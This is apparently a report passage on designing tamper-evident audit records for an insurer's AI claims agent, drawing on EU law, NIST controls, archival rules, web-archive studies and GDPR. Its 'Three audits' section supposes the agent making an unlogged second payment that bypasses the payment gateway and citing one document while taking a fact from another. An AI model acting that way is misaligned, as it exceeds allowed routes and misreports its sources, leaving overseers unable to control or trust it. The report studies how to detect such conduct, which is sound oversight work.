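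Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. It doesn't require hashes, signatures or an outside party to hold checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* also points out this gap. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, but the insurer isn't an outsider.

The article also does not mention sources, except for the database and matching input of biometric systems. A provider could argue that a log with the time, tool and result of each call is enough. A regulator could reply that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that nobody can trace a decision about a claim without the documents it was based on. The regulator's argument is stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

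### What NIST's guidance adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that many companies follow voluntarily. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST encourages organisations to document their systems but, as Stone notes, deliberately prescribes no format for logs.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific. It calls for log entries that give the type of event, when and where it happened, its outcome and who was involved. It also calls for logs to be protected from unauthorised changes and deletion, and lists cryptographic protection and storage on a separate system as stronger options. It therefore goes further than Article 12 on tampering. But NIST wrote the catalogue for ordinary computer systems, and uses the "source" of an event to mean the component or person that caused it, not a document that a model read.

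In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting these controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Either version would be a good place to require snapshots of what an agent received. Until a regulator or a standard requires these snapshots, the insurer can require them in its contract with the agent's supplier.

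## One agent run recorded from source to payment

To put such a requirement in a contract, the insurer has to specify what the record of a run should contain. The record below shows this for the storm-damage payment. Its design is new to this report and combines the rules and systems described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The filled-in record

The eight events may not cover every step of the decision. Duranti's *Digital Diplomatics* lists six steps in an office procedure: initiative, inquiry, consultation, deliberation, deliberation control and execution. In the insurer's run, the request is the initiative, the search and its replies are the inquiry, the manager's approval is the deliberation control, and the payment is the execution. The agent consulted nobody. The deliberation is missing. Event 6 records only the drafting of a sentence about the roof, and no event shows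 who proposed paying $8,400 or why. The design therefore stores the agent's payment proposal with the approval at event 7.

All the values in this table are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Event 3, engineer's report | Event 6, drafted sentence | Event 7, approval | Event 8, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the entry | Tool gateway | Recorder between the agent and the model | Approval system | Payment gateway |
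| Time on 9 November 2026 | 10:02:07 | 10:02:31 | 10:41:50 | Permitted 10:41:52, bank's reply 10:41:54 |
| Content or arguments | Report dated 18 March 2024, all 14,212 characters | "The roof was last inspected in March 2024" | Manager 2207 approves paying $8,400 to the account ending 4471 | Pay $8,400 to the account ending 4471 for claim W-20881 |
| Hash | PDF 4be1…90, extracted text a27c…5d | Sentence 77d0…c3 | Screen the manager saw e915…08 | Arguments 1c6f…b2 |
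| Supporting passage | None needed | Event 3, characters 4,118 to 4,158: "Roof inspected on site on 14 March 2024." | The same passage, shown beside the draft | Repair quote of $8,900 in event 1, excess of $500 in event 4 |
| Links to earlier entries | Replies to 2 | Model's input held 1 to 5; sentence cites 3 | Covers 6 and the payment proposal | Permitted by 7 |
| Independent record | Mail gateway, 6 November, PDF hash 4be1…90 | Model supplier's copy of the reply | Sign-in server's entry for manager 2207 | Bank's payment 60318, same account and amount |

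Every entry also includes the run's identifier, the claim number, its own number and the hash of the entry before it. The payment has two entries, one made before the gateway sends the call and one made after the bank replies, so the run has nine in total. At 10:41:55 the recorder sends a checkpoint and the number of entries to an outside auditor.

The recorder, not the agent, writes these entries. It copies the model's reply as it passes, so the record is evidence of the reply's wording and of which documents were in the model's input. The citation to event 3 is still the model's claim, which the recording does not verify.

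The entry for the engineer's report needs two hashes, one for the PDF and one for the text a program extracted from it, because the model received only the text. The mail gateway can confirm only the PDF, so the entry also names the extraction program and its version. An overseer can then repeat the extraction and compare the results.

The entry for the approval includes the screen the manager saw, following Duranti's distinction between a stored record and a manifested one, which is the record as it appears to a reader. The manager approved what was on the screen, which may have left out most of the stored report.

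The passage supports the date but not the word "last". If a person or a second model notices this, they should record it in a separate entry with its own author and time.

### The rule behind each field

Nobody wrote these archival and legal rules for AI agents, so the matches in the table are analogies.

| Requirement | Rule behind it | Field | Overseer's check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
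| Related records stay together | Archival bond (InterPARES A.1) | Run identifier, claim number, links | Follow the links from the payment back to the request | Whether a linked document had any influence |
| The model received this text | Authentication (Rule 901) | Snapshot, writer, time | Open the snapshot from event 3 | Whether an engineer wrote the report |
| The text is unchanged | Certified copies (Rule 902(14)) | Hashes, outside checkpoint | Recompute and compare | Changes made before the first hash |
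| Every hand-off is known | Chain of custody | Both hashes, extraction program | Extract the text again | Whether a lost photograph or table mattered |
| The source supports the sentence | Sufficient facts or data (Rule 702) | Position of the passage | Read the passage and the text around it | Whether the agent used it |
| Others can test influence | Repeatability (ISO/IEC 27037) | All inputs, model version, settings | Change the date and rerun | What happened in the original run |
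| A person with authority decided | Control over procedure (diplomatics) | Approver, account, amount, screen | Compare the approval with the payment | Whether the manager read the report |
| No payment is missing | Comparison with outside records (InterPARES) | Bank's payment number | Match every bank payment to an entry | Payments through another bank |
| Administrators leave traces | Access privileges (InterPARES A.2) | Separate administrators' trail | Look for access after the run | Access through an account the trail doesn't cover |
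| Deletion follows a rule | Integrity metadata (Duranti) | Planned deletion date, location of copies | Confirm that every listed copy has gone | Copies that nobody listed |

### Three audits of the record

Suppose an employee replaces the engineer's report a month after the payment with a version that gives March 2023. The new PDF's hash doesn't match the one recorded in event 3, 4be1…90. If the employee also rewrites that entry and recomputes the later hashes, the log no longer matches the auditor's checkpoint.

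The checkpoint doesn't cover the roughly 40 minutes between the report's arrival at 10:02 and the end of the run. If someone replaced the report and its entry during that time, the checkpoint would match the new version. The hash that the mail gateway recorded three days earlier would still reveal the change.

After a mismatch, the insurer would need a back-up or the engineering firm's copy to recover the original report. If the report was already forged when it arrived by email, all the hashes will match, and only a comparison with the firm's copy can reveal the forgery.

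In the second audit, the sentence cites the report, but the agent took the date from the web page at event 5. No field shows this. The cited passage exists, the model received it, and it supports the date. The model's input also included the web page, but it included the request and the policy terms too, so the page's presence there doesn't show that the agent took the date from it.

The snapshots can more easily rule out the web page as the source of the date than confirm it. If the page contains no date and nothing from which the model could work one out, the date must have come from elsewhere. If the page does give March 2024, the overseer has to test whether the agent relied on it, by rerunning the agent from the stored inputs with the documents changed to give conflicting dates. If the sentence uses the web page's date in, say, 90 of 100 reruns, the page was probably the source in the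 original run too, though the reruns can't prove it. The overseer can't do these reruns if the supplier has retired the model.

In the third audit, the agent paid the policyholder $8,400 a second time by a route that bypassed the payment gateway. No field in the insurer's log shows this either. The entry numbers have no gap, the hash chain verifies, and the auditor's checkpoint matches, because the second payment was never in the log.

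The overseer can find the second payment, which is not in the log, by taking each payment on the bank's list and looking for it in the log. The bank's list has two payments totalling $16,800. Starting from the log would miss the unlogged payment, because the one logged payment does appear at the bank. The overseer could tell whether the agent or a person made the second payment only if the bank also recorded which program's credentials it received. The insurer could prevent such payments by having the bank refuse any without an approval number, if the bank offers that service.

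### Why a web address is a poor record of a source

The overseer in the second audit needed the text of the web page. If the log had kept only the page's address, it might have been useless by the time of the audit.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) estimated that half of all addresses in its sample stopped working within two years, and half of those for pages deep within a site stopped working within one. The studies drew their samples from different collections, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for the pages an insurer's agent reads, but even the lower one would be too high for evidence in a dispute.

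A link that still works may lead to something else. In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, revisited web pages cited for 6,156 claims in a dataset from 2023. A simple program, which downloads a page without running its scripts, got these results:

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Page gone | 11.0% |
| Site blocked the program, or the download failed | 36.4% |
| Download reported as successful, but without usable content | 12.2% |
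| Usable content | 40.5% |

An overseer who relied on such a program could therefore check only about two in five of these citations, though a person with an ordinary browser could open more. An AI model also sorted the downloads, and a review of a sample suggested that it rejected too many usable pages.

Among the usable pages that had supported their claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer did. By contrast, *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found that the content of over 75% of web references in scholarly papers had changed since they were cited. The studies cover different pages, but together they suggest that most changes leave the cited fact intact. Readers need an earlier copy of a page to tell whether a change affected the cited fact.

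Even an overseer who opened the link a minute after the agent might see a different page, because the agent's search service may have used an older stored copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unique codes on web pages they controlled, asked AI search services about the pages, and compared the answers with their server's log. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused copies they had fetched for other customers. After a page changed, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about 30 minutes later, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give outdated ones for a day or more. In a test on 90 real homepages that change often, Anthropic's service relied on a copy over an hour old for 65% of its answers, and over a week old for 7%.

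The services also dropped parts of pages. None of the three read text that a page adds by running a script, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. After the researchers repaired a page that had failed to load, Anthropic's service kept reporting the failure for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours, so an agent that reports finding nothing may be relying on an old error.

The insurer's snapshot should therefore contain the tool's reply, not a fresh download of the same address. The entry should record both when the agent requested the page and when the service fetched it. Of the services Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's reported the fetch time. An insurer that fetches pages through its own gateway avoids the problem, because the gateway can store exactly what it passes to the model.

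The entry also needs a field for the kind of reply the server sent. Web servers send the code 200 for a successful request, but Zhang found that about a fifth of pages downloaded with that code lacked their main content. Some were error pages, and others asked visitors to prove they were human. If the log for event 5 held only an address and a 200, an overseer might conclude that the agent had read an article when it had received just a loading message.

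### What web archives can add

A web archive can supply a copy that the insurer didn't make. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's dataset and found copies of about 72% in the Wayback Machine. About 16% of the addresses were dead but had an archived copy, 10% were dead without one, and 18% still worked but had no archived copy. These figures may overstate how many recent pages are archived, because the Wayback Machine takes in pages from the same collection that Pew sampled.

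Coverage may also get worse. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that major publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, have begun blocking the archive for fear that AI companies will take training data from it. Even where a copy exists, the archive may have made it months before or after the agent's visit.

An archive can also tamper with its copies. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that the operator of archive.today, a site unrelated to the Internet Archive, had changed a name in some archived pages during a dispute with a blogger. The English Wikipedia had cited the site almost 700,000 times, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026). The editors agreed to remove the links.

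A hash is rarely a reliable way to check whether an archived page, as displayed to a reader, has been tampered with. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days. Each time, they computed a hash from the page and everything embedded in it, such as images. For 88% of the pages, the hash changed at least once. A hash can change without tampering because archives add banners and rewrite links when they display a page, and scripts can produce a different result on each visit.

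The insurer should therefore save the reply as its gateway received it and hash that file. When the agent relies on a public page, the gateway can also ask the Internet Archive to save a copy immediately. The two copies won't have the same hash, but an overseer can compare the relevant passage in both. The engineer's report and other private documents can't go to a public archive, so the insurer depends on its own copy and the sender's.

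### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

Snapshots kept as evidence also contain the policyholder's address, bank details and perhaps photographs of the home. People can ask an organisation to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation can refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs it for legal claims. An insurer can therefore usually justify keeping the record of a disputed payment, but it would struggle to justify keeping every snapshot forever in case somebody complains.

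A common compromise is to delete the content and keep its hash, so that the chain still verifies. If the engineering firm still has its report, the insurer can use the hash to show that the firm's copy matches what the agent received. But if nobody has a copy, the insurer can't tell from the hash whether the date in the report was March 2024 or March 2023.

The compromise may also erase less than it seems to. Like a one-word approval, an eight-digit account number is easy to guess from its hash, because an ordinary computer can try all 100 million possibilities within minutes. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret. If the insurer deletes the random value too, nobody can test a guess, but nobody can confirm a surviving copy of the document either, because both require the same calculation. The insurer might therefore delete the random value for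 bank details and keep the one for the engineer's report, whose full text is much harder to guess.

A remaining hash can be personal data even if nobody can reverse it. The entry around it also contains the claim number and the time, which show that a particular person claimed for storm damage that day.

Deleting one file may also leave other copies. An agent's software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so a recorder that saved each call in full would store the engineer's report again in every model call after event 3. The design instead stores the text once, and later entries refer to it by its hash. Deleting that text removes it from all of these entries, but not from back-ups or any copies the model supplier keeps.

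For back-ups, the insurer can encrypt each snapshot with a separate key and delete the key. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses this method in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the EDPB warns in the guidelines that deleting the key protects the data only until somebody breaks the encryption. This matters less for back-ups, which the insurer can overwrite after a few months, than for a public blockchain, where nobody can remove the encrypted data.

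The outside auditor's checkpoint poses little risk to privacy because it is a single hash computed from a whole run. Nobody can use it to test a guess about an account number without the rest of the hashes.

The insurer can also erase part of a document. If the software hashes each page of a claim form separately, the insurer can delete the page with the bank details and still prove that the page with the repair quote is unchanged.

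Every deletion needs its own entry with the date, the rule that required it and the person or program responsible. Without one, an overseer can't tell a lawful deletion from the destruction of evidence. The insurer should set its deletion dates before any dispute and suspend deletion of a run's records as soon as somebody complains. Otherwise an employee could use a privacy rule to delete an embarrassing report.

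### Storage for 10,000 runs a day

The estimate below assumes that every run resembles the storm-damage claim.

| Item | Size per run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's report as a PDF with photographs | 2,000 KB | Assumption |
| Web page | 158 KB | Median homepage measured by Chen and colleagues |
| Extracted text, model's text and log entries | 100 KB | Assumption |
| Policy terms | Close to zero | One stored copy serves every run |
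| Total | 2,258 KB | |

At 10,000 runs a day, this comes to 22.6 gigabytes a day, or about 8.2 terabytes a year for one copy. The log entries would take up only 17 gigabytes a year, at nine entries per run and the 512 bytes per event that *Agent Flight Recorder* measured.

An agent that researches the web would need more storage. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 41 cited addresses per question for OpenAI's deep research agent and 113 for Google's. If an insurer's agent kept 113 pages of 158 KB from each run, the pages alone would take up about 65 terabytes a year.

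Storing each text only once also saves more space in longer runs. Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times and each call adds 10 KB to the input. Storing each text once takes 1 MB. If the recorder stored the full input of every call, it would store 10 KB, then 20 KB, and so on up to 1,000 KB, for a total of 50.5 MB.

The insurer doesn't need to keep the records of every run for the same length of time. A reasonable policy would treat a run as high-stakes if it pays or refuses a claim or changes somebody's cover, and as low-stakes if it only answers a question or sends a routine update.

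| | Low-stakes runs | High-stakes runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of runs | 90% | 10% |
| Log entries, arguments, approvals and quoted passages | 12 months | 7 years |
| Snapshots and full model inputs | 90 days, and 12 months for a random 1% | 7 years |
| Outside checkpoint | Once a day | Before each payment and at the end of the run |
| Storage once the oldest runs start to expire | 2.0 terabytes | 5.8 terabytes |

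The seven years are the six that English law generally gives people to sue over a breach of contract, plus one in case a claim arrives at the last moment. An insurer elsewhere would use its own country's time limit. The storage figures assume that the entries and passages kept from a low-stakes run take up 20 KB.

This policy needs about 7.7 terabytes of storage, while keeping everything for seven years needs 57.7. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the insurer would save about $1,000 a month, less than an eighth of the roof payment. Privacy is therefore a much better reason than cost to delete low-stakes snapshots early.

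The insurer can use the random 1% to test whether citations match their sources and whether a new model handles old cases differently. The sample also helps the insurer find errors that nobody complains about.

The hardest part of the policy is deciding which runs are low-stakes, because the stakes may become clear only later. A routine letter with the wrong deadline could cause a policyholder to lose an entire claim, and the complaint might come after the 90 days. The insurer can look up how long past complaints about such letters took to arrive, and lengthen the period if many took more than 90 days.
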